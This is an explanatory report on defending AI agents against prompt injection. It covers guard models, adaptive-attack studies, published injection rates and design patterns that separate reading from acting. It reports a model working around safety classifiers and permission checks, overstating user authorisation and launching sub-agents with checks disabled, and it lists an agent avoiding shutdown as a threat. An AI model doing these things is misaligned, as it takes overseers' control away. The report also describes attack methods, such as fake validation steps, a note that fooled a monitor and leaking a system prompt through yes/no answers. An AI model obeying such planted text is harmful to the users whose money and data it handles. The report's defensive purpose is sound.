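JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* describes a malware sample designed to stop an AI scanner from answering at all. A scanning system that counts a missing verdict as a clean one would let the file through. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) lists pattern matching and checks on a program's behaviour among the older methods that still work against files containing this kind of text.

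### The case for guards

Defenders of guard models can accept these criticisms and still want one, because an attack then has to fool both the guard and the assistant, and a developer can add a guard without rebuilding the application. If a hostile review fools the assistant one time in ten, and the guard independently misses one attack in ten, only one hostile review in a hundred does harm.

Guards also stop many of the attacks that people send in practice. When Zhang, Zhong and their team tried an older test's pop-ups, which stated the harmful request openly, several defences reduced the attacks' success to nearly zero. Roy and colleagues found that a warning and marks throughout the text of a résumé cut obedience to embedded instructions from about 96% to below 6%, though one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, continued to comply. Their remedy changes the prompt instead of adding a guard, but it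 shows how much a simple measure can do against an attacker who does not adapt.

The strongest reason to use a model is that some rules depend on meaning. In the rule "Do not share sensitive data", for example, what counts as sensitive varies with the situation and is hard to express in a formal policy language. In an example from *StepGuard* (2026), an agent read a social media post and changed a network's settings based on its content. The guard traced the change to untrusted content and identified the step at which the agent had acted on it. A check on the command's format would have found nothing wrong.

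The same guard approved an agent that was submitting academic work under another person's identity. It had checked for injected instructions, leaked data and damage to systems, and there were none. A guard can recognise dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, but developers cannot know in advance which ones it will miss.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against making model-based defences the only security boundary, though it accepts that such defences can substantially reduce successful attacks and that controls outside the model take engineering effort and make the system less useful. Brauchler likewise considers "watchdog" models an interesting extra layer but inadequate as the main defence.

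### One text that gets past both models

The one-in-a-hundred estimate assumed that the two models fail independently. If A means that the attack fools the agent and G that the guard misses it, the chance of harm is

$$P(A \cap G) = P(A)\,P(G \mid A)$$

The attacker chooses the text, so they can search for wording that makes both factors large. An attack tuned to a known defence is called an adaptive attack, and such attacks had already broken twelve defences for text-based models. Attackers may not have to tackle the model and the guard at once. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers optimised text separately for each, then got past both together.

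Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested this with 180 web pages for each of two types of agent. Both types received screenshots, and one also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. A pop-up asked for something ordinary, such as signing in again. The attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, entered text on a fake sign-in page or granted a permission before the guard raised an alarm. The attacker knew how the guard worked but had no access to its internals. It used a model to revise the pop-up's wording and the pages' appearance, with at most ten trials per page.

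| Attack success rate | Screenshots and page elements: fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Screenshots only: fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

Without a guard, the fixed attacks succeeded 89.3% of the time against the first agent and 92.0% against the second. SnapGuard seemed to stop most of them, but nearly all its alarms came from a measure of the screen's visual complexity. Plain borders and sparse pages triggered these alarms, and the attacker could change how the pages looked. DeAction had a better basis for raising alarms because it compares each action with the user's task, but it also raised them in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with the first agent.

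The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average across all the study's defences, including warnings in the agent's own prompt. The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Most pop-ups succeeded against it when it had no guard, so protection depended almost entirely on the guards. A more resistant agent would lower the first factor in the equation. The results are therefore strong evidence about these guards but weaker evidence about how often a well-trained agent with a guard would fail.

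The team then retrained WARD-2B on its attack pages. The success rate of the fixed attacks fell to zero, but the guard now flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups with one agent and 76.7% with the other, compared with 1.1% before. Someone using such an agent for ordinary browsing would soon want to turn the guard off. The zero success rate is also weak evidence of how the retrained guard would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

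### An alarm that cannot switch off the sensors

Brauchler's factory, where fixed checks and a failsafe back up the model that can halt production, shows how to use a model's judgement without depending on it. If the model is the only safeguard, a faulty or manipulated one can leave dangerous machines running. A temperature sensor could prevent this by triggering the emergency stop through a circuit that the model cannot reach. Production then stops when

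$$\text{model raises alarm} \;\lor\; \text{sensor exceeds limit}$$

The model can add a stop for a danger that no sensor measures, but it cannot cancel a stop. An attacker who controls the model can still halt production for no reason or hide a danger that the fixed checks do not cover. Brauchler considers missed dangers far more serious than false alarms, which the factory can reduce to a tolerable number by adjusting the model.

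The equivalent in the web shop is to allow a purchase only if a fixed check permits it and the guard does not object. The guard can then refuse a purchase that the check would allow, but an attacker who persuades the guard still can't make a purchase that the check forbids. Under the rule in *WebAgentGuard*, by contrast, the guard's approval is enough for an action to run. If nothing else checks the action, an attacker who persuades the guard can get it to run, as in the factory without its sensors.

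This arrangement is harder to use when the attacker's goal is to change the model's verdict itself. An employer can confirm a licence with the body that issued it, whatever the résumé contains, but has no independent measurement of which of two candidates is better. Baxi and colleagues suggest extra scrutiny near the cut-off, where small manipulations matter most. However, an applicant who gains six places from one sentence may land far enough above the cut-off to avoid that scrutiny.

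## Can a model be made robust enough to deserve the trust?

If a shop's model ignored every instruction that attackers planted in reviews, the shop would need neither a guard nor a redesign. Nobody sells such a model, but the best models of 2026 resist injection far better than their predecessors did, and their developers publish some failure rates. A low failure rate offers less protection if attackers can try many times or learn from each failed attempt.

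### Teaching a model whom to obey

Much of the improvement comes from training. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI described an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything that arrives from tools. The model learns this ranking from examples. When a lower-ranked instruction is compatible with those above it, the example answer follows it, so a customer who asks the shopping assistant to reply in Spanish gets Spanish. If the instruction conflicts with them, the example answer is what the model would have written had it never seen that instruction. For a kettle review that ends by telling the assistant to order a coffee machine, the example answer might simply summarize the kettle's merits.

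In a related method, used by StruQ and SecAlign, the application puts the data between reserved markers and strips those markers from incoming text, so an attacker cannot insert them. The trainers then plant commands in the marked data and reward the model for continuing with the user's task. Shilov and colleagues compared SecAlign with their gates.

Training makes the right answer more likely on texts that resemble the training examples, but the model does not look up the ranking before it answers. Most of the dispute about robustness concerns texts unlike those examples.

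### The case for yes

Firms already trust people whom fraudsters can fool. An accounts clerk reads email from strangers all day and will sooner or later pay a forged invoice, so the firm trains the clerk, caps what one clerk can pay and writes off the remaining losses. If a model accepted fewer forgeries than the clerk, rejecting it on security grounds would leave the firm worse protected. A developer could then judge a model as a bank judges its fraud controls, by how often they fail and how much each failure costs.

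The rates have also fallen. AI companies publish a report called a system card with each major model, and Anthropic's cards now include success rates for injection attacks. The figures for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, come from VentureBeat. Those for Mythos Preview come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on that model's card, and the coding rates for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from a summary by Digital Applied (2026):

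| Claude model and test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, using a computer through its screen, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Mythos Preview, external benchmark | 1 | 0.1% |
| The same | 100 | near zero |
| Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
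| Fable 5, coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The security company Gray Swan built the external benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute, using 19 scenarios. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company replaced both in November, so even these results describe a superseded model.

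A single attack success rate can be a poor measure of a model's robustness. Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in a coding environment, but attacks succeeded in more than half the tests when it worked through a screen, even with safeguards on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. Attackers mostly target agents through tools and outside content, so an agent's developer should look at the failure rate for those attacks.

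### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic acted on the argument about fallible people when it made automatic approval the default in Claude Code. The tool used to ask the developer before it ran most commands, and a model now makes most of those decisions. Anthropic's main reason is that people review the requests poorly. Developers accept nearly every request, and the more requests they see, the less carefully they read them. Some switched the checks off. Without the model, commands would therefore often run after a careless approval or with no check at all.

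The test results support the change. In the July 2026 evaluation that Willison relayed, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in this mode. If p is the true success rate and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no success is

$$(1-p)^{720}$$

which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.42%. The test therefore makes a rate above roughly one in 240 unlikely, for attacks like those the testers tried. That is a good result for one developer. It leaves more room for harm if thousands of developers have their agents read the same poisoned page.

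To deserve automatic approval, a model must also do more than resist injection. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model launched sub-agents with permission checks disabled. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, as the model tried to finish the user's task. No attacker was involved, so an injection test would not have revealed them. Mythos 5.1 was also somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify, a weakness an attacker's text might exploit.

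### What happens to a low rate after a hundred attempts

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, show how the number of attempts changes the picture. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p at 4.7%, the prediction and the measured rates compare as follows:

| Attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
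|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The model did much better over a hundred attempts than the formula predicts, most likely because 4.7% is an average over targets of very different difficulty. If the attacks never work on 37% of the targets and work 7.5% of the time on the rest, the overall success rate is 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly as measured. Other mixtures would fit these three rates equally well. Near-identical attacks would have a similar effect, since a model that resists one probably resists its copies.

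Variation of this kind can only lower the combined rate. If target i has its own success rate $p_i$ and the average is $\bar p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

so the simple formula gives a ceiling for an attacker who repeats attempts without learning from them. This helps a developer whose application happens to be one of the hard targets. For an attacker who can find the soft ones, the average is too pessimistic. In the example, a hundred attempts on a soft target succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

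By the same arithmetic, Opus 4.6, at 17.8% per attempt, should have failed almost every screen-based test within 30 attempts, but it withstood 200 attempts in about a fifth of them. For Mythos Preview, a rate of 0.1% per attempt means that at most 9.5% of tests should fail within 100 attempts, and the measured rate stayed near zero. Fable 5's 0.41% is ambiguous. If it is the share of all attempts that succeeded, up to 56% of scenarios could fail within 200 attempts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, the result is far stronger.

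None of this arithmetic covers an attacker who studies each failure and writes a better attack.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested what such attackers can do in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve published defences, each with a method suited to it. For most of these defences, the attacker's reported success rate had been near zero. All the methods run the same loop: propose a text, score how well it works, keep the most promising ones, and use them to write the next.

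The methods differ in how they propose the next text. Gradient attacks use the target model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to change. Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks and rewards it for better scores. The search attack uses a model to rewrite earlier attempts based on the target's responses, and keeps the best candidates. In the fourth method, people wrote the attacks in an online competition with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes.

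Ten of the defences address injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address users who try to get harmful answers for themselves. The automated attacks had these results:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks off parts of the text and tells the model which to attend to | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the data | above 95% |
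| RPO | adds a protective prompt, optimised against known attacks | 96–98% |
| StruQ | trains the model to ignore commands in data | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | trains an agent's model in a similar way | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against harmful requests | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | inspect text with a separate detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | does the same | 71% |
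| DataSentinel | checks whether the data stops a model from repeating a secret | every case tested |
| MELON | reruns the agent without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The results for MetaSecAlign show most clearly how much a fixed test can miss. It let through only 2% of the attacks that come with the AgentDojo benchmark, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time on tasks from the same benchmark. A developer who had seen only the 2% figure would have had good reason to think the problem was nearly solved.

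The attack texts that worked were often dull. One, aimed at Prompt Sandwiching, presented the attacker's task as a validation step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of fulfilling that request. In the web shop, a review could claim that the assistant has to place a test order before it can confirm the kettle's price. Against MELON, the search soon began adding a note that told any software summarising the file to ignore the injected instruction. The instruction then took effect in the real run but not in the comparison run, so MELON didn't flag it.

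Human attackers did even better than the search attack, which succeeded 69% of the time on the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared the two. Together, the human competitors broke every one of those scenarios, although most of their individual submissions failed. For one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. The competition still produced an attack that worked against MELON, though the 0.4% rate reported alone would make the defence look strong.

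The study is a limited guide to products. The team gave the attackers plenty of computing power and in several tests let them see a detector's confidence score, which a stranger posting a review would not see. The team tested whether the defences would break and did not measure how much breaking them would cost a criminal. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

The team faults training on a fixed collection of attacks rather than training in general. In image recognition, models became meaningfully more robust when trainers generated fresh attacks against the current model throughout training, though only against the kinds of attack they generated. OpenAI has used a version of this approach for the agent in its Atlas browser, training an automated attacker to find new injections and then training the agent against them. The falling rates in Anthropic's system cards suggest that better training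 can help considerably, although the cards report results for whole models and so cannot isolate the effect of training.

### Later defences under the same kind of test

Few later defences have been tested against an attacker who knows how they work. One exception is the learned gates of Shilov and colleagues, which largely withstood attackers trained against them. Defences for web-browsing agents had little such testing before autumn 2026. A November 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues broke most of the web guards it tested. According to the study, WARD's developers had hardened it against adaptive attacks on text, WebAgentGuard's had tried one fixed instruction aimed at the guard, and DeAction's had not considered tailored attacks.

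Their study also tested defences that rely on the agent's own resistance. Three were prompt warnings to ignore injections or pop-ups. None of them reduced the fixed attacks' success rate, and for one agent the rate rose from 89.3% without a warning to 93.7% with one. A fourth defence, In-Context Defense, showed the agent four worked examples of careful reasoning. For the agent that saw only screenshots, it cut the fixed attacks' success rate from 92.0% to 36.9%, but the rate rose to 69.8% once the attacker adapted the pages. Such examples seem to protect best against the attacks they depict. The rate stayed lower, at 46.7%, on adapted pages that asked for a password, because the examples had shown the agent refusing to enter one.

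Zhang and colleagues tuned attack pages against one small open model, then tested the finished pages on two other open models that the attacker had never queried. Average success across the defences was still between 83.9% and 94.7%, depending on the model and type of agent. The attack needed up to ten trials against the agent, which a careful company could notice and block, but an attacker can avoid this by tuning the text privately on one model and sending only the finished version to another. These experiments don't show whether text tuned on a small model would also work on a leading commercial one.

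### When is a low rate low enough?

Defenders and critics of a low rate can agree on every number so far. They disagree about whether attacks happen at some average rate, like accidents, or whether attackers choose their targets, as burglars do.

The comparison with staff and fraud works where each loss is small, visible and reversible. Customers can return coffee machines they never ordered, the shop can delete the hostile review after the first complaint, and a limit on order size keeps any one loss small. The expected cost is roughly the number of readings times the failure rate times the loss per failure, and the shop can weigh it against what the assistant earns. The same is true of sorting support email, issuing small refunds, and writing code in a sandbox that holds no secrets, for a person to review. In these cases, reducing the failure rate from 2% to 0.4% is worthwhile because it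 removes four fifths of the losses.

That sum doesn't work when the attacker needs only one success. A thief who steals a company's merger plans gains nothing from a second copy, and a second theft does the company little more harm. The relevant risk is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, over as many attempts as the thief chooses to make. The same applies to paying new accounts, deleting records that have no backups, and releasing software to other people's computers. The attacker also chooses the target in these uses, so an average that includes the scenarios hardest to attack understates the danger in the easiest ones.

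The comparison with a clerk is also weaker in these cases because copies of a model are alike, and anyone can buy access to the same model and practise unseen. Clerks differ, so a letter that fools one may not fool the next, and a fraudster who practises on them risks alerting somebody. However, a company that discovers a successful trick can retrain or replace every copy of its model at once, which no employer can do with its staff. This helps most when somebody notices the first attack, which may not happen because an agent that has leaked data may still give a harmless-looking answer.

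In December 2025, writing about Atlas, OpenAI said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it with scams and social engineering. It said its training makes attacks harder and more expensive. In September 2026 it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say of its alignment tests that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This caution applies at least as strongly to injection, because attackers look for the settings that testers missed.

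A developer can reasonably rely on Claude Code's automatic approval and its measured rate for a practice project in a sandbox with nothing worth stealing. But that rate covers only the attacks somebody has thought to test, so it isn't enough to justify automatic approval on a machine that holds the keys to a company's payment system.

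## How can these weaknesses be found in a design?

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on what a successful attack could do. A designer can work that out on paper before anyone builds the system.

### Putting an attacker in the model's place

Brauchler's method for doing this is called Models-As-Threat-Actors. Brauchler's slides reduce it to one instruction: replace every model in the design with a threat actor, and see what that does to the threat model. For more precision, he suggests replacing only the models that receive untrusted data. Combined with the advice in NCC Group's articles, this gives a procedure:

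1. List every model, including guard models and models that only write summaries. If the application calls one model with two different sets of tools, list it twice, because an attacker in its place would have different powers each time.
2. For each entry, list everything that may enter the context window and everyone who can write it.
3. Imagine that an attacker writes the model's output. The more precise version skips any model that reads only trusted data.
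4. Write down what this attacker could read, change or send.
5. Mark every answer that would be unacceptable if the least trusted writer from step 2 did the same thing directly. Each mark is a trust boundary in the wrong place.

Suppose the web shop has added a guard model that reads new reviews and hides suspicious ones. An attacker who replaced the guard could let hostile reviews through or hide honest ones, but could not spend anyone's money. An attacker who replaced the assistant could order anything in the catalogue, delete the customer's account and read whatever the customer had typed. Reviewers aren't allowed to do any of these things, so the assistant fails the test. In the more precise version of the test, it fails only after it has fetched the reviews, which is the step where the design flaw lies.

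An answer to step 4 that considers only tools is too narrow. Brauchler's 2024 article describes a program that reads a model's output as a comma-separated table, where one extra comma can corrupt the data. It also describes a model restricted to rating a user's joke "funny" or "unfunny". An attacker can submit a "joke" that tells the model to answer "funny" if the developer's instructions begin with a letter from A to M. Each answer roughly halves the candidates, so five questions identify a letter, and the attacker can then move on to the next. Models sometimes answer wrongly, but repeating the questions corrects for that.

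Someone outside the company can't easily carry out step 2. Brauchler therefore recommends giving security testers the architecture documents, the developer's instructions and a list of the systems that send data to the model or receive its output.

### The shopping assistant as a matrix

The answers fit into a matrix of sources and sinks. A source is a place from which data reaches the model, and a sink is where the model's output has an effect. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the company uses the same analysis for ChatGPT because an attacker needs both a source and a sink. In the example on Brauchler's slides, a user's own profile is a harmless source when the model only replies to that user. The same profile counts as "excessive agency" when the model can write to the system's internal configuration, presumably because users have no right to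 change it.

For the shopping assistant, suppose that sellers write the product descriptions and that answers may contain images:

| | Customer's messages | Public reviews | Product descriptions | Conversation history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to the source | the customer | anyone | any seller | the customer and the model |
| **Sink:** text of the answer | no harm | misleading summary | misleading recommendation | earlier falsehood repeated |
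| **Sink:** images in the answer | no harm | chat leaks to a reviewer's server | chat leaks to a seller's server | chat leaks in a later answer |
| **Sink:** buying tool | the customer's own order | unwanted order | unwanted order | unwanted order later on |
| **Sink:** account deletion | the customer's own choice | lost account | lost account | account lost later on |
| **Sink:** conversation history | no harm | hostile text stored | hostile text stored | hostile text copied forward |

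The column for product descriptions is easy to forget because the descriptions look like the shop's own text. NCC Group mentions product titles, along with reviews, as places where an attacker might plant an instruction.

Suppose the developers had checked a list of components instead. The review database only stores text and can't take actions. The buying tool accepts orders only from a signed-in customer. The conversation history contains only the words of the customer and the shop's assistant. The developers might also switch off the buying tool while reviews are in the context window, remove the reviews once the assistant has summarised them, and switch the tool back on. The reviews and the tool would never be available together, and every component on the list would pass.

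In the matrix, the conversation history appears twice, as a sink and as a source, so an instruction that a reviewer gets into the summary can still reach the buying tool. The entry "the customer and the model" was therefore incomplete. To complete it, let D(s) be the people who write to source s directly. Everyone who can influence s is then

$$W(s) = D(s) \cup \bigcup_{r \to s} W(r)$$

where r → s means that a model reading source r can write to s. The designer applies this to every source until no set grows any further. For the shop, one pass adds every reviewer and every seller to the writers of the history.

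A source can also affect a sink that none of its text reaches. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) treats an audit as tracing untrusted sources to privileged tool calls, and gives the example of an agent that runs a tool if an email contains the word "urgent". The shop's customer might ask the assistant to buy the kettle if reviewers call it quiet. The reviewers then decide whether the order goes ahead, although the tool call contains none of their words. A designer who traced only copied text would leave that cell empty.

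### A quicker test

A full matrix takes time, and a designer may first want to know whether a proposed agent needs one. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October that year, asks about three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session, meaning a single context window. An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions or another reliable check must validate them. The shopping assistant fails this test because it reads reviews, can use a customer's account and places orders.

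Meta's main example is a bot that reads a user's email and sends replies. A spam message could tell it to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The designer can remove A by letting the bot read only mail from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real data. The designer can remove C by letting the bot send only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An agent may also change configuration partway through, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

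The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *New prompt injection papers* but soon objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". He argued that an agent with A and C can do damage without any private data, because a stranger's text can make it change things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can therefore act only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

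Ayzenberg's reply meets the objection but makes the test slower, because the designer now has to decide which systems are sensitive, which is much the same work as filling in the matrix. An agent that reads the web and posts to a public forum in the shop's name passes only if the forum account doesn't count as sensitive. The test also has a gap when a system combines only A and B. A model that scores CVs against confidential criteria may pass because it has no tools, but an applicant who hides a line in a CV wants only a better score, which requires no tools. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the lower-consequence outcomes that the rule doesn't cover, but for an employer it could be the main harm.

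Even so, Willison considers the rule the best practical advice available while nobody has a reliable defence against injection. It is more useful for rejecting designs than for approving them. An agent with all three properties and no supervision needs a redesign, but one with only two still needs a closer look.

The rule can also miss a danger when several agents work together. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) applies it to a team of agents that approves and makes payments. Each agent follows the rule on its own, but the agents pass text to each other, so the paper labels each tool with the properties it brings and traces the messages from agent to agent. A team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that can change state, as they can in this team.

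### Four conditions for a secure action

The tests so far concern what a model is able to do. The March 2026 framework of Siu and colleagues asks whether one particular action is legitimate, given who asked for it and why. It requires four things:

- **Task alignment (T):** the agent may pursue the user's goal, and its steps so far serve that goal.
- **Action alignment (A):** this action serves the goal too.
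- **Source authorisation:** the instructions behind the action came from somebody the system has authenticated, such as a signed-in customer.
- **Data isolation (D):** all the data in the action may pass from its source to its destination.

Suppose the customer has two saved cards and asks the assistant to order the kettle. One review claims that orders for this kettle go through only with the card ending in 9876, so the assistant uses that card. The task is right because the assistant is still buying the kettle, and the action is right because the purchase requires payment. But a reviewer chose the card, and the system has not authenticated the reviewer as someone who may make that choice, so the action fails only source authorisation. Siu and colleagues argue that this condition is necessary, using a nearly identical case in which a recipe website chooses the payment method.

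Their combined definition doesn't fit that argument. If S(a) is the set of sources whose instructions led to action a, and Auth is the set of authenticated sources, it amounts to

$$\text{secure}(a) \iff T \land A \land \big[\forall s \in S(a): s \in \text{Auth} \lor A\big] \land D$$

The "or A" is meant to let a user tell an agent to follow a stranger's recipe. But the definition already requires A, and A alone satisfies the bracket, so source authorisation can never reject an action that the other conditions allow. The reviewer's choice of card therefore passes if the data may flow to the payment system. A designer who uses the framework should apply the stricter wording in the list to choices that belong to the user alone, such as which card to charge or whom to pay.

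Siu and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and class the known attacks by the conditions they violate:

| Attack | Condition violated |
|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | source authorisation and action alignment |
| User tells the agent to override the developer's instructions | task alignment |
| User asks for something the agent must never do (a jailbreak) | task alignment |
| User borrows the agent's wider permissions | source authorisation |
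| Agent drifts to a different goal | task alignment |
| Agent adopts a goal of its own, such as avoiding shutdown | source authorisation and task alignment |
| Agent uses a permitted tool for an unrelated purpose | action alignment |
| One user's data reaches another user | data isolation |
| Attacker tampers with the tool itself | task alignment |
| False permission planted in memory | source authorisation |

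The order for the coffee machine belongs in the first row. The classification helps a reviewer notice which conditions a design never checks. Siu and colleagues found few defences that address data isolation, and many tests can't detect violations of it because they erase the agent's memory between tasks.

Nobody can yet apply all four conditions automatically. Finding out which text caused an action is an open research problem, and judging whether an action serves a goal usually takes another model, which may make mistakes when attacked. The framework covers only one agent working for one user. It can also allow steps that are each harmless but together cause harm, as when an agent copies a sensitive file into a shared folder and later opens that folder to everyone.

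### From a possible path to a real weakness

A filled cell in the matrix means that an attack is possible, but it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed. An attack that usually fails could be in the same cell as one that often works. OpenAI reports that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but one from 2025 worked half the time in testing. It was an email asking the assistant to submit an employee's details to a fake compliance system.

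Automated code searches can find far more possible paths than confirmed weaknesses. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, searched 67 agent projects and found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file. The analysis could trace an input to 41% of them. Cui also reproduced a separate set of 22 behaviours, of which one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and 20 were covered by safeguards. This set is too small to give a rate for the whole collection, but it is a good reason not to report every sensitive operation as a flaw. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) likewise treats the 1,566 paths it found in 11 agents as candidates, then runs the agents to see which paths lead to real failures.

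Missing sources are a more serious problem, because nothing in the matrix shows that a column is missing. A tool description from an outside service, a link preview or an old memory can bring in a stranger's text. Code analysis finds some of these sources, but frameworks hide many connections from it, and Cui's tool can't detect permissions that exist only when the program runs. A developer can also print the full context window from several real sessions and try to name an author for every piece of text. The developer has to repeat this check whenever a tool is added.

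The method can also make a mostly sound design look dangerous. Brauchler, in *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, describes a shop that keeps reviews away from any model with privileges, where the worst a hostile review can do is cause an incorrect summary. An attacker in the summarising model's place could write anything on the customer's screen, which sounds alarming. But a dishonest reviewer could already mislead customers who read the reviews themselves. If the summary adds little to that harm, the shop can reasonably accept the risk, provided the screen doesn't load images or run code from the model's text.

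## How can the work be split so that the model with power never reads untrusted data?

The shopping assistant fails Brauchler's test because the model that reads the reviews can also make purchases. A developer can assign reading and buying to separate models, so that a hostile review reaches only a model that cannot spend money.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The principle covers answers as well as tool calls, because an answer can contain a link that leaks private data or text that manipulates a model later. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current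 kind of language model, so each design rules out some tasks in return for protection.

### One model to act and one to read

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model, which takes the user's requests and may use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted data and may use none. Ordinary code, which he calls the controller, runs both models and stores results as variables. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the system works like this:

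1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email and names the result `$VAR1`. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's context window.
4. The quarantined model writes a summary, which may say whatever the email's sender wanted. The controller stores it as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
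5. The privileged model writes an answer containing the name `$VAR2`. The controller replaces the name with the summary as it displays the answer to the user.

The variable does a similar job to the question mark in a parameterised SQL query. The privileged model decides what to do before the controller fills in the stranger's text, so the text cannot change the decision. Brauchler, who calls a very similar design the gatekeeper pattern, points out that a single model is enough. The developer can call it twice with different tools.

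*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes a version that hides less from the privileged model. The planner chooses one step at a time, and a monitor lets it read the result of an earlier step if only trusted data went into that step. Otherwise the planner gets a reference to the result. The paper proves that untrusted data cannot influence the sequence of steps, but an attacker may still influence the data that those steps process.

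That can be enough to do harm. Suppose the privileged model requests the email address in a message, then sends a report to whatever address the variable holds. The person who wrote the message chooses who gets the report, even though the privileged model never reads the message.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related leak. An agent gives a quarantined model the user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks for a reply, and sends the reply to the attacker. The quarantined model has no tools, but it can quote the notes in its reply. A designer can prevent this by keeping the notes out of that model's context window, or by labeling the reply as private and having code refuse to send it, as in CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025.

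### Choosing the steps before reading

In the simplest of the six designs, the action selector, the model only matches a request to one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the result. A customer service bot might offer a link to the last order, the password settings or the payment settings. Untrusted data cannot influence which action the bot takes, though a person may still read something misleading on the page that opens. The developer has to foresee every useful action, and the model can't search through files or compare reviews.

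In the plan-then-execute design, the model writes a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, and the code permits only those calls. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read today's calendar and then write an email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add another call or change the address, but it can put anything in the body of the email.

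The boss then receives an attacker's words under the user's name, perhaps a request to approve a payment. The message might also contain a prompt injection aimed at the boss's own assistant. When the assistant drafts a reply to an attacker's email, it could hide private information in invisible characters, so even a careful user might approve the reply.

A developer can narrow this gap by fixing more of the email's text in advance. For a schedule, code could fill in a template with times and room numbers and leave out event titles, which strangers can write. This wouldn't work for an email that summarises a document, because the summary has to be free text.

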